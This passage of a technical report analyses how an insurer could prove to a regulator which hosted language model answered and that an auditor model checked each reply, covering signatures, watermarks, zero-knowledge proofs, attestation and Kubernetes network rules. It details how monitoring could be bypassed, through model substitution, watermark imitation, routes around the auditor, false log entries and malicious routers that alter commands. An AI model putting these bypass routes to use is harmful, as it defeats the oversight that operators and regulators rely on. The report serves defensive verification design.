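| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 5.34 s (1.16×) | 8.86 s (1.93×) |
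| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.33 s (1.77×) | 5.94 s (7.89×) |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.59 s (1.77×) | 6.03 s (6.70×) |

The notary's work grows with the length of the transcript, not the size of the model. Chat software usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so later messages take longer to notarise. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below 3×, which fits the first message, but four of the five models exceed that by the 32nd. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising older turns to keep the transcript short.

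Anyone who holds the notary's signing key can sign a forged transcript. The public notary in the study accepted at most 4 KB of outgoing text per session, which is too little for an insurer that sends several pages of policy wording with each question. The insurer could run its own notary with a higher limit, but it would then hold the key, and the regulator would have no reason to believe the signature. Running the notary in a TEE would help, and it added only about 12% to the time for a 32-message session. Several independent organisations could also share the notary's role.

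The insurer can still choose which notarised transcripts to show. It could ask M the same question five times and submit only the best reply. It could also reuse an old transcript, because the scheme does not guarantee freshness. Notarisation therefore does not support the coverage claim. A transcript of a call to G's endpoint gives some support to the execution claim, since it shows that the vendor's server received this particular draft and returned "send".

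### Signed responses

A willing provider can sign its own replies, which makes the notary unnecessary. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) specifies an extension that adds such signatures to existing language-model APIs. The insurer uses an added field in its request to ask for a signature and supply a nonce, a random number used once. The provider's software puts the request and the reply into a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't affect the hashes. It hashes the request together with the nonce, hashes the reply, and signs both hashes. Anyone with the request, the nonce and the reply can recompute the hashes and check the signature.

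Many services send a reply in chunks as the model writes it, and a signature on each chunk would not reveal that some were missing. AEX links them instead. Let r be the hash of the request, C₁ to Cₙ the chunks, H the hash function, and ‖ the joining of two strings. Leaving out some fixed labels and an optional second request hash, the chain is

$$h_0 = H(r), \qquad h_i = H\big(h_{i-1} \,\|\, H(i \,\|\, C_i)\big)$$

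The provider signs the last value, hₙ. If someone deletes, reorders or alters a chunk, every later value changes. If the stream stops early, the final signature never arrives.

Legitimate software also changes messages. A gateway might add default settings to the request and remove phone numbers from the reply, and either change would break a simple signature. AEX lets the gateway sign a receipt that links the message's hash before the change to its hash afterward. The insurer checks that the receipts form an unbroken chain and decides whether it trusts each signer. It doesn't need to see the intermediate versions, but it can't tell from a receipt whether a change was reasonable.

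Guan states that a valid signature does not show that the reply is true, that the provider used particular weights or hardware, or that it added no hidden system prompt, retrieved documents or policy text. A provider that has replaced M with a cheaper model can still sign the cheaper model's replies. Song (2026) dismisses signed receipts in *FlashProve-Next* because the signer is the party whose cheating the client wants to detect.

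That objection is correct for the identity claim, but signatures are still useful in a dispute. If a signed reply includes M's name, the provider can't later deny claiming that M answered that request. If an inspection then showed that a different model was running, the insurer would have firm evidence of a breach. The signature also protects the insurer if a customer accuses it of altering the reply.

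Checking a signature took only 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds at the median in Guan's prototype. The test ran on a single computer with a simulated provider, so it did not measure performance in a production service. The nonce also protects privacy. Without it, someone who sees the hash of a short, predictable question could work out the question by hashing likely candidates.

### Watermarked reasoning summaries

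*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires the provider to let an outside auditor prepare its models in advance. This is a different group from the one that tested the shadow APIs, and the auditor here is an organisation rather than a program like G. Some hosted models reason in hidden text and return a short summary of that reasoning with the answer. The group's system, SUMMARK, puts a statistical mark in the summary.

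For each model that the provider enrols, the auditor uses a secret key to select a list of words that covers about 30% of the vocabulary. Any two models' lists may overlap by at most 30%. The auditor then trains an adapter for each model. The adapter is a small set of additional weights that makes the model more likely to use words on its list. The training also rewards fluent summaries and penalises confusion with other models' lists. The provider switches the adapter on only while the model writes a summary.

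To check a reply that claims to come from model m, the auditor counts how many of the summary's tokens are on m's list. Call this count c and the summary's length T. The score is

$$Z_m = \frac{c - \mu_m(T)}{\sigma_m(T)}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the count in genuine summaries of that length. Suppose genuine summaries of 200 tokens contain 100 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 7. A summary with only 65 would score −5, which is strong evidence that m didn't write it. The auditor sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 1% of genuine summaries.

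At that setting, SUMMARK caught an average of 99.9% of substituted summaries on mathematics questions, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming questions. The lowest rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. Ordinary text classifiers averaged between 25% and 87%. SUMMARK could also flag many quantized models, which text classifiers failed to do in other tests. For three of the four models in the main tests, it caught at least 91% of summaries from 8-bit versions. For the smallest, Qwen2.5 1.5B, it caught between 4% and 45%, depending on the subject. All four models had 7 billion weights or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies usually rent.

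Only the summary carries the mark, so a provider could run M just long enough to write a genuine summary and let a cheaper model write the answer that the customer reads. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to the summary unless some other mechanism links the answer to it.

The scheme also assumes the provider can use the adapters without copying them or learning the lists. Zhang and colleagues don't build the protected channel this would require. Even without the secrets, a provider could train its own adapter on summaries it had observed, and in the worst case the test accepted 62.9% of these imitations. Rewriting summaries through a second language cut the average detection rate on mathematics to 79%. Publishing the lists would make forgery easy, so only the auditor can run the test, and the insurer and the regulator have to trust the auditor's result.

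### Activation fingerprints and re-execution

A verifier that has a copy of M's weights can check a reply more directly by running M again. When M processes text, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. The provider can send a compact fingerprint of some activations with the reply. The verifier then runs the same question and reply through its own copy and compares the results. If it knows the seed that the provider used for its random numbers, it can also repeat the choice of words. The comparison has to allow for small differences in the numbers that different chips produce.

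TOPLOC, SVIP and DiFR are published schemes of this kind. According to Guan, SVIP identifies a model by its hidden representations. Song considers such methods effective when the verifier has the weights, the full text that the model received and the random seed. An insurer that rents an open model can get the weights, but it needs the provider to disclose the seed and any system prompt the provider adds. A customer of a closed model normally has none of the three, and neither does the regulator unless the developer supplies them.

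An insurer that rents M can still use re-execution, by occasionally renting a machine and rechecking a random sample of replies. If it could run M itself for every reply, it wouldn't need to rent M.

Suppose the provider sends 1% of calls to a cheaper model, and each check is decisive, meaning that it always flags a false call and never flags an honest one. A single random check misses the substitution with probability 0.99. For 300 independent checks, the probability that at least one finds a false call is

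$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the service, so 300 are enough for a hundred thousand calls or for ten million. If only 0.1% of calls are false, the insurer needs about 3,000 checks. The number of checks grows in proportion to 1/s, where s is the share of calls that are false, while the number of samples needed for MMD grows at least as fast as 1/s².

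The result assumes that each check is decisive, but SUMMARK flags 1% of honest summaries, so 300 checks on an honest provider would raise about three alarms. If the provider substituted 1% of calls, the insurer would expect about six. To tell these two cases apart with 80% power and a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider, the insurer would need to check roughly 800 summaries.

The insurer should also choose which calls to check only after it has received the replies and the provider's fingerprints. Otherwise, the provider could run the real M only for the chosen calls. Sampling from customers' actual traffic also avoids the problem that Anthropic's sticky routing posed for outside tests.

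### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Zero-knowledge proofs are meant for cases where the provider won't disclose the weights. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Here the statement would be that the reply came from running a particular model on the user's request.

The obstacle has been the time it takes to produce a proof. Grigor and colleagues quote about 15 seconds per proof for an image network with 61,000 weights, compared with about 3 seconds to notarise a call to a model with 8 billion. Song cites FlashProve, a more efficient earlier system that takes 71 to 93 times as long on one graphics chip as an ordinary eight-chip server takes to read the prompt. These systems also replace the model's arithmetic with an integer version, which sometimes chooses different words. When that happens, an honest provider can't produce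 a valid proof of the reply it sent.

FlashProve-Next, Song's own system, keeps the ordinary arithmetic and checks only parts of the computation:

1. The provider publishes a short string, called model_id, that commits it to the weights, their precision, any hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words.
2. It serves requests normally and records intermediate results.
3. After each reply, it commits to the record. A hash that depends on this commitment selects random pieces of the computation.
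4. It proves, without revealing the numbers, that each selected piece follows from its inputs within a stated rounding error.

Anyone who has model_id, the request, the reply and the proof can check the result on an ordinary processor. Song argues that this is better than a TEE, which moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware and works only on certain hardware.

The same sampling arithmetic applies within a single reply. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random pieces include at least one wrong piece with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. At σ = 0.5, seven pieces give a 99% chance, but Song uses 105 in each of three groups. The provider computes the selection itself, so it could discard a selection that includes a wrong piece and try again. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of finding a selection with no wrong pieces for one group is at most 2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

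These default settings give no guarantee against a provider that skips or falsifies slightly less than half of the computation. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 pieces instead of 315 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Song defends the high default by arguing that common ways of saving money affect most of a reply. On Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, simulated 8-bit quantization put 68% of the computation outside the tolerance when each piece was counted separately. The system's own rule also counts pieces that depend on faulty ones, which raised the figure to 100%.

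The proofs still require far too much computing for a customer chat. Song's first version took 3,878 seconds to prove one exchange of 152 tokens with Qwen3-0.6B, which the model had processed in 3.84 seconds, and the proof took up 150 megabytes. A newer version took 570 seconds and produced a proof of 8 megabytes, but on a larger graphics card, with 153 pieces and a weaker guarantee. The newer version also requires the client to hold back a random seed until the provider has committed to its record. If the provider committed to every reply and proved only the 300 that the insurer picked at random, the proofs would take about 47 hours of computing, for a model much smaller than most commercial ones. Recording the intermediate results also reduced the first version's serving speed by 53 to 85%, which Song attributes mostly to a copying step that the newer version replaces.

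An honest provider can also fail the check. A default setting in PyTorch, the software that many providers use to run models, put 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows of numbers outside the permitted rounding error. With the setting changed, none of roughly 393,000 pieces from two small models failed. On prompts of about 32,000 tokens, a dishonest provider could skip more than half of the computation and stay within tolerance if it knew exactly which parts of the text M would give little weight. Recording one more number per step reduces the share it could skip to about a third.

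These results come from a single independent researcher. Song has used software to verify parts of the mathematics, but the argument that the newer version reveals nothing about the weights is still incomplete.

A valid proof would be the strongest evidence in this section for the identity claim, but it would cover only the model behind model_id. Someone would still have to establish that this model's weights are the ones described in the regulator's test report. The proof also wouldn't cover text from other models, including reasoning summaries and the verdicts of external classifiers, so G would need its own commitment and proofs.

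### Routers between the operator and the provider

Many operators reach a provider through an API router, a service that offers several providers' models at one address. OpenRouter, from the Gemini experiment, is an example. The router ends the client's TLS session and opens another one to the provider, so the whole conversation is in plain text on the router's machine. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious router can copy passwords and keys from it. If the model's reply tells a programming assistant to run a command, the router can change the command, or replace the name of a software package with a similar name that belongs to an attacker. It can also limit these attacks to conversations that contain certain words, so that they don't show up in tests. A router used by the insurer could change an amount in a reply, or keep what a customer wrote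 about her illness.

The evidence above helps only partly. A notarised transcript would identify the router's server, because that is the server the insurer contacted. A provider's signature would reveal a changed reply but wouldn't stop the router from reading it.

Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS that handles the client's text inside a TEE. There, a relay of 851 lines of code receives the text, passes it on and returns the reply, changing neither. The router's ordinary machine handles login, billing and the choice of account, and never receives the text. Before sending anything, a helper program on the client's side requires an attestation and compares the reported measurement with one the client obtained by rebuilding the published source code. The relay can connect only to addresses written into its code, so the router's administrators can't redirect the text to a server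 of their own.

Tampering and copying worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The relay added about 6 milliseconds per request, measured with a local stand-in for the provider. The administrators still learn the length and timing of messages, the token counts and which provider the client used. The protection also depends on somebody reading the relay's code carefully, since a measurement identifies code but doesn't show that it is harmless. To test whether clients could do this, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations in the code and asked two AI coding agents to look for them. One agent found eight and the other found all ten.

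AEGIS proves the route a message took, but not which model answered. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and the model are honest. The relay identifies the provider by its ordinary web certificate, because a provider that doesn't use a TEE has no measurement to check. If the provider serves a quantized version of M, the relay still passes on its replies unchanged. The router's administrators can also choose among the approved addresses and accounts, so an insurer that wants only Google's own endpoint would need a relay that lists nothing else.

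The insurer gets this assurance while the connection is open, but AEGIS does not give it a signed reply to show a regulator later. Guan's design could fill that gap, since it lets a program in a TEE sign the link between a request and a reply. To provide evidence about the model itself, the provider would have to run M in a TEE as well. The relay could then check a measurement of the provider's TEE instead of only a server's name, though Xie and colleagues leave connections between TEEs largely to future work.

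## A model or auditor in the operator's own cluster

An insurer that runs M on its own machines can check directly which model it is running, rather than inferring it from the replies. Its engineers can hash the weights before loading them, choose the precision, write the system prompt, set the temperature and record the random seed behind each reply. If a customer disputes an answer about a burst pipe, the engineers can start a second copy of M with the same files and settings and run the question again. They also hold G's log, so they don't have to ask a vendor for it.

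An insurer can run a model in its own cluster only if it can download the weights. It normally has to rent a closed model, unless the developer lets customers host sealed weights under hardware attestation. An insurer that rents M can still run an open-weight G in its own cluster.

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, tested this combination with an open-weight auditor that reads a request and the action another model proposes, such as a database query, and predicts whether the action is correct. Because they ran the auditor themselves, they could read the probabilities behind its verdict. They scored predictions by AUROC, the chance that a correct action ranks above a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. Using the probability of the verdict, instead of asking the auditor to state its confidence as a number, raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. On 139 programming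 tasks, a large open auditor scored 0.825, while the closed model's stated confidence in its own actions scored 0.598. Pooled over five other datasets, a smaller auditor beat the closed model's self-assessment by only 0.022.

### From a signed file to a running pod

The insurer's evidence about M begins with the developer's signature. A model usually comes as many files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The Open Source Security Foundation publishes a format that lists every file with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list, so the check fails if even one configuration file is swapped. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced software for making and checking these signatures. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue this way, according to its *Model Signature Verification*,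 and IBM's *signature verification* page gives the command for checking its Granite models. The command specifies the IBM identity that must have signed, because a valid signature from anyone else would not show that the model came from IBM.

A thief who steals a long-lived signing key can sign anything in the company's name. In *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the open-source signing project Sigstore describes its alternative. The person or automated job signing the model proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, where the company can look for signatures it didn't authorise. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that anyone verifying the model also checks that the signature is in this public log, called Rekor.

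After downloading the signed files, the insurer has to decide whether to use them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate" for this decision. "Attesting" here means signing claims about files, which needs no special hardware. The developer supplies signed claims about how it trained the model, such as the data, code and software versions, and about the release, such as the file format, scan results and any program code in the package. Each claim includes the hash of the exact files it describes, so nobody can attach it to a different model. The gate checks the signatures and the format, scans the files for malicious code, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records each decision.

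In Tan and colleagues' worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a format that allows code to run while the model loads. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. If the team then loads it in an isolated environment and it tries to open network connections, the gate can block the model. Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how well this works, and they concede that such checks can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare input triggers.

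Next, the cluster has to admit the pod. An admission controller is a component that examines each request to create a pod before the cluster accepts it. Kubernetes (2023) describes how one checks signatures on container images:

1. An administrator writes a policy and marks the part of the cluster where it applies.
2. Someone asks the cluster to create a pod.
3. The controller checks the image's signature against the policy.
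4. If the check passes, the cluster downloads the image if necessary and starts the pod. If it fails, the cluster refuses the pod.

The insurer should also pin each image, as it does M's version, by requesting it by hash.

M's weights are usually too large to put in the image, so the image check doesn't cover them. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that verifies signed models inside the cluster. Red Hat's version inserts an extra container into the pod to check the model before the main program starts. It acts on pods with particular labels, so the insurer would presumably need another admission rule that refuses any model-serving pod without such a label. The system prompt and G's rule file need hashes and signatures too.

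A check at admission doesn't cover what happens to the process afterwards. An administrator with enough rights can open a command line inside the running container and alter G, or an attacker can exploit a bug in the software that serves M. Sigstore's add-on can repeat its check at intervals. According to the project's notes, *model validation operator*, a failed recheck logs an error and marks the validation container as not ready, but the container keeps running. (In Kubernetes, an "operator" is a program that automates work in the cluster, not an organisation.) Kubernetes normally stops routing new requests to a pod that isn't ready, so a failed recheck can take M out of service. However, the recheck reads the files on the disk, while M's replies come from the copy in memory, so someone who loads altered weights and then restores the original files would pass the recheck.

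Runtime monitoring can catch some of these changes. In a lab build by the network company Cisco (2026), sensors on one cluster's machines reported 130,000 to 160,000 program starts, file operations and network connections a day. Tan and colleagues propose similar signals as an optional input to their gate. The same administrators may be able to switch the sensors off, which is one reason to run the pod under hardware attestation.

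### Where to put the auditor

The choice between a sidecar, a gateway and a listener probably has little effect on speed. In tests by Gosmar and Dahl, simple rules took well under a millisecond per message, while a language model on a laptop took several seconds. They also cite measurements of a similar system in which passing a message from one agent to another added about 7 milliseconds, or 0.11% of the total time. If that holds for the insurer, almost all of the delay comes from G's computation.

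| Placement | Can G stop a reply? | Can network rules make G the only route to M? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar next to the chat program | Yes | No | Every chat pod needs its own copy of G |
| Separate gateway | Yes | Yes, with the exceptions below | If G fails, the service stops |
| Passive listener | No | No, because G isn't on the route | Customers may read a bad reply before anyone reacts |

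Gosmar and Dahl also describe hybrids. The insurer could run fast rules in a gateway and send copies to a slower language model, which would find some of what the rules missed.

### Network rules and the route to the model

A Kubernetes network policy is a rule about which pods may connect to which. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* confirms two facts that matter for the coverage claim. The rules apply to whole pods, so a sidecar and its main program are subject to the same rules. A pod also can't block connections to itself, so containers in one pod can always reach each other over the loopback address, which a machine or pod uses to connect to itself.

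If the chat program and G share a pod and M runs in another, a policy on M's pod can't distinguish G's connections from the chat program's, because both come from the same pod. If someone reconfigures the chat program to call M directly, a policy that allows G's connections will allow that one too.

Moving G to its own pod removes this ambiguity. M's pod can then refuse every connection except those from the gateway. Entuit's *Securing Self-Hosted LLMs and AI Agents on Kubernetes* includes a network policy that admits traffic to the model's port only from pods with the gateway's label. The gateway authenticates callers. Entuit chose a separate gateway over a sidecar in the model's pod because network policies don't govern loopback traffic, so Entuit thought nobody could prove that the sidecar was the only path to the model.

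There is a partial exception if G is a sidecar in M's own pod, because a policy can then open only G's port to the rest of the cluster. Istio uses the same security boundary and doesn't allow a client to bypass another pod's sidecar. G would then cover requests from every other pod, but not from a program inside M's pod, which could still reach M over loopback. The insurer would therefore have to establish that the pod contains nothing else that passes messages on.

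The network policy also doesn't always make G the only route to M. The cluster accepts a policy even if its networking software doesn't enforce policies, and the policy then has no effect. Traffic from the machine that hosts M's pod always gets through, so anyone who controls that machine can bypass G. Policies are also additive, so if one allows a connection, no other can block it. An administrator could give the letters department direct access to M by adding a new policy, and an inspector who read only the original would still conclude that G was the only route. Anyone who can put the gateway's label on another pod can also open a route without changing the original policy. As of version 1.36, network policies can't log which connections they allowed or blocked, so the insurer needs other software for that record.

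A policy on M's pod doesn't stop the letters department from using an outside model instead. To control outgoing traffic, Istio recommends an egress gateway, which is a single exit from the cluster, and network policies that block every other way out. It warns that its setting for refusing unknown destinations doesn't guarantee they are blocked, because a program can bypass its sidecar.

The insurer can test all this by starting a pod without the gateway's label and trying to reach M. Vendors sometimes publish their claims before completing such tests, as Cisco's case study shows. Cisco put its auditor, AI Defense, at a shared gateway and states that a misconfigured or compromised application can't bypass inspection, because network rules force every application through the gateway. In the same document, Cisco reports that it had defined two tests of those rules but had not yet validated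 them with captured evidence, so its claim still rests on the configuration alone. One test would check that the rules stop a new pod from reaching a model until someone adds permission, and the other that they stop and record an intruder's attempt to move between workloads.

Even a gateway that handles every request may not inspect all of M's input. In Cisco's build, the gateway inspects the customer's question before the application adds passages from a document store. A malicious instruction in one of those documents reaches M unchecked, though G still inspects M's reply. By default, the product logs only the messages it blocks, so an insurer that kept that setting would have almost no record that G had examined the replies it approved.

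### What the arrangement costs

Cisco's build used ten servers. Four of them held a total of 16 graphics cards and served five models. Cisco put two of those four in a separate cluster for the auditor, so that G's models wouldn't compete with M for the cards. This was a vendor's demonstration, and Cisco gives no prices. A small insurer might need far less hardware, since a 4-bit model with 70 billion weights fits on one large card. The insurer would still pay for the card at night, when few customers ask questions, whereas a provider can spread the cost of idle time over many customers.

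The insurer also takes over security work that the provider used to do. Entuit notes that vLLM, a common program for serving open models, doesn't require API keys by default, so any pod in the cluster may be able to use M until someone restricts access. CNCF adds that a gateway can't solve supply-chain problems such as a tampered model, because the insurer has to deal with those when it deploys the model. The staff who do this work need the same access that leads outsiders to doubt the records.

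In return, customers' text can stay on machines the insurer controls, although "on-premises" products may still exchange data with the vendor's cloud. Cisco's auditor, for example, inspects messages locally but receives its policies from Cisco's cloud and sends event data back. Cisco states that prompts and responses never leave the enterprise, but it hadn't independently captured the outgoing traffic to prove this.

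### What a customer or regulator can check

The insurer's engineers can inspect every step from the signature to the network rules. The regulator can verify the developer's signature on M, but it must rely on the insurer's word that the cluster loaded the signed files. The insurer's administrators can edit the admission records, the network policies and G's log. If the regulator asks for a demonstration, the insurer can set up a correct pod just for that occasion.

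An append-only log with outside witnesses deals with later editing. The insurer records each event as an entry, which could contain the time, the version of G, the verdict and a hash of the reply together with a random number (to prevent guessing, like the nonce in a signed response). For four entries e₁ to e₄, the insurer hashes each entry to get aᵢ = H(eᵢ), then joins and hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Leaving out some fixed labels, the root is

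$$R_4 = H\big(H(a_1 \,\|\, a_2) \,\|\, H(a_3 \,\|\, a_4)\big)$$

To prove that e₃ is in the log, the insurer hands over e₃, a₄ and the hash of the first pair. The regulator recomputes R₄ from these and checks that the result matches the original value. For a log with a million entries, the proof contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A witness is an organisation outside the insurer that keeps the latest root and signs a new one only if it extends the old one. Suppose the log grows to eight entries, and let S be the combined hash of the four new ones. The new root is

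$$R_8 = H(R_4 \,\|\, S)$$

The insurer gives the witness S and R₈, and the witness recomputes R₈ from S and its own copy of R₄. If an administrator has since changed e₂, the altered log has a different R₄, and the insurer can't practically find an S that makes the two values of R₈ match. The regulator could be the witness, since a witness has to store only 32 bytes at a time and sees no customer text. If everyone insists on a root signed by the witness, it is also harder for the insurer to keep one log for the regulator and another for customers. As with a notary, the protection disappears if the insurer controls the witness, and several independent witnesses are better than one.

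The log can still contain false entries. If G crashes on 12 September and a script writes "checked, send" next to every reply until the evening, the witness still signs the root, every later proof is valid, and nobody can alter the false record. The insurer can also leave events out. If the letters never pass through G and nobody writes an entry for them, the tree shows no gap. The insurer can also freely rewrite recent entries until the witness receives the next root, so with daily roots an administrator has up to a day to hide an outage.

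The log is still useful, because an insurer that gives a false story has to choose it early and can't revise it. If an engineer later reveals the crash, or the machine's records show that G's process wasn't running, the regulator has a false statement that the insurer can't withdraw. An administrator who discovers a September outage in October can no longer alter September's log.

Open weights also let the regulator check the identity claim by regenerating logged replies that it picks at random after a witness has signed the root. The insurer would have to hand over the text, settings and seeds. The insurer could log M's replies and send customers different ones, but a customer who kept her reply could compare it with the logged hash if the insurer had given her the random number. Rerunning G on the same drafts shows the regulator what verdict G would have given, but not that G gave it before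 the customer read the reply. For that, the regulator still depends on an entry written by a machine that the insurer controls.

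## Hardware attestation and what it covers

The insurer's administrators can fake a log entry because they control the machine that runs G. If G runs in a TEE, they can still stop it or cut its network connection, but they can't read its memory. If they start a different program in its place, the hardware reports a different measurement. Remote attestation lets someone outside the machine check the measurement.

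### Attesting one verdict

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A confidential virtual machine keeps its memory encrypted under keys that the real machine's administrators never hold. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Suppose the insurer runs the sidecar G in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, and the relying party is a customer whose app can check signatures. Attesting one verdict could then work like this:

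1. The processor creates the virtual machine and hashes its firmware. The firmware hashes the operating system before starting it, and the operating system does the same with G.
2. The customer's app sends her question with a nonce n.
3. M drafts a reply. G reads the input x (the question and the draft) and returns a verdict y. It computes a hash D of all three and asks the processor for a quote, a signed statement that contains the measurements and D.
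4. The app receives the reply and the quote. It checks that Intel's certificates vouch for the signing key, that the measurements match the expected ones, and that it gets the same D from its own nonce, the question, the reply and the verdict "send".

The hash in step 3 could be

$$D = H\big(n \,\|\, H(x) \,\|\, H(y)\big)$$

Imitation hardware fails the certificate check, and an altered G fails the measurement check. A replayed quote contains the wrong nonce, and a quote for another reply contains a hash that doesn't match x.

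The measurements are hard to fake because software can add to the registers that hold them but can't overwrite them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, give the rule for adding data d to a register R:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, d)$$

If the operating system loads an altered G, the register gets a different value, and the altered G has no practical way to compute further data that would restore the expected value. According to *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a separate Intel program on the host, called the quoting enclave, signs the report with a key certified by Intel.

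The quote has 64 free bytes for D, and the hardware signs whatever the program puts there. A program that wrote "send" without reading the draft would get an equally valid quote. The quote therefore supports the execution claim only if someone has read the measured code and found that it computes D from the text it examined.

A regulator who receives n, x, y and the quote in October can repeat all the checks. But the regulator didn't choose the nonce, so it isn't evidence of when G ran. The insurer would also need something like a witnessed log to show that the quote existed in September. Producing a hardware quote for every reply may be slow, so G could instead create a signing key inside the TEE, have the hardware attest to the public half once, and sign each verdict with that key. Wang, Luo and colleagues use this method for the agent program that manages their machines.

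Many relying parties leave the checking to a verifier, a service that compares the evidence with reference values (the expected measurements) and reports the result. A verifier has to parse data from machines that may be hostile. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing verifiers do this with a separate plugin for each type of hardware. A bug in one plugin can compromise the results for all hardware types. The paper's design runs the hardware-specific code in a sandbox and includes that code's hash in the result, so a relying party can see which code checked the evidence.

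### Where the expected measurement comes from

The measurement check compares two hashes, but neither shows what G does. The customer's app needs to get the expected hash from someone the customer trusts, or from someone who has compiled G from its source code and obtained the same hash.

Reading the source code doesn't reveal changes made during the build. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) cites the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which attackers broke into the company's build server and added code to its software updates. The source repository contained no trace of the change. If SolarWinds had published the hash of such an update as the expected measurement, the attackers' version would have passed attestation.

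A build is reproducible if the same source always produces the same file, bit for bit. An outsider can then compile G and compare hashes, as clients of the AEGIS router do with its relay. Timestamps, file order and folder names can end up in the compiled file and change its hash. The Debian operating system took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. In its 2023 release, 2% of packages still weren't reproducible, down from 6.1% in 2017. Hugenroth and colleagues add that reproducibility improves security only when independent people keep rebuilding the software and comparing the results.

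One paper proposes attestable builds, which compile the program inside a TEE. The TEE downloads the source, records its hash and runs the build in a sandbox. The hardware then signs a statement linking the source hash to the finished file. In the paper's tests, this added 42 seconds of start-up time and about 14% to the build time, or up to 68% with stricter sandboxes. Anyone who relies on such a build has to trust the hardware vendor, whereas a reproducible build requires trusting that at least one builder is honest. But attestable builds also work for closed software. G's vendor could show its source to an audit firm under a non-disclosure agreement, and the insurer could then check that its copy of G was built from the source the firm had read.

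Every security patch changes the measurement, so whoever keeps the reference values has to add new ones. They also have to withdraw old ones, because an old version of G with a known vulnerability still has a genuine hash. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* includes expiry and revocation among the requirements for a store of reference values.

### Graphics processors and weights

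G may be small enough to run on an ordinary processor, but a large M needs a graphics processor (GPU), which is outside the virtual machine's protected memory. NVIDIA's H100 and several later GPUs have a confidential mode in which the processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange, and the GPU signs a report about itself. According to Schambach and colleagues, software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU signs its report with a key that it generates at start-up. A second key, built into the chip, certifies the first. The software checks that NVIDIA's certificates cover these keys and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware and compares each measurement in the report with them.

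A valid GPU report shows that the GPU is genuine, in confidential mode and running the expected firmware. It doesn't identify the program that sends work to the GPU, so a relying party also needs a report from the processor. Intel describes this combination as more secure than attesting the GPU alone, because the processor's TEE establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data flowing between them. Outsiders have limited means of checking the GPU's side. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that there are no public specifications, so it reconstructs the design from scattered documents and experiments.

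Neither report identifies M unless the measured software does so, because the weights usually arrive as separate files after the virtual machine has started. For attestation to cover the weights, the measured program that loads them has to hash all 140 gigabytes as it copies them into protected memory, compare the result with an expected hash, and stop if the two differ. This is stronger than the cluster check that rereads files on disk, because the program hashes the same bytes it loads.

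The expected hash also has to come from a source that administrators can't change. The measurement covers the hash if it is part of the program's code. But if the program reads it from an environment variable (a setting that the cluster passes to a container at start-up), an administrator can change both the hash and the weights without affecting the measurement. NVIDIA warns that such settings remain untrusted unless the attestation service delivers them in sealed form. M's system prompt and G's rule file need the same protection.

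Cai and colleagues note that users also need a way to get the hashes of the weights and the serving software, and that the serving software should be open source. If M is closed, a published hash doesn't let the regulator inspect the weights. But an external evaluator could put the hash of the tested weights in its report, and the regulator could compare it with the hash in the service's attestation.

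### Virtual machines, pods and processes

Hugenroth and colleagues point out that the hardware guarantees for a confidential virtual machine cover only what it loads at start-up, not what happens inside it afterwards. If the insurer makes a whole Kubernetes node confidential, the quote can show that the right operating system started, but not that G is among the node's pods, because those start later.

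Confidential Containers, an open-source project, deals with this by giving each pod its own small confidential virtual machine. A program called the agent starts the pod's containers and follows a policy that lists what it may run. Schambach and colleagues warn that a cluster administrator can still use "kubectl exec" to open a command line inside the virtual machine and read sensitive data. NVIDIA states that the agent's policy blocks such commands when they are unauthorised, and its *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists "kubectl exec" among the tests that must fail before a system goes into service.

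Both accounts can be right, because the outcome depends on what the policy allows. The evidence is tied to the policy, but Sadri Sinaki and colleagues report that Trustee, the project's verifier, shows only the policy's hash. A relying party therefore needs the policy's text to check it against the hash and see whether administrators may open a command line. TrustMee adds a component that lists the permitted images, commands and debugging settings in the attestation result.

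If G is a sidecar, it shares its pod, and therefore its virtual machine, with the chat program. The TEE doesn't separate the two programs, so the relying party has to check the chat program's image and settings as well as G's.

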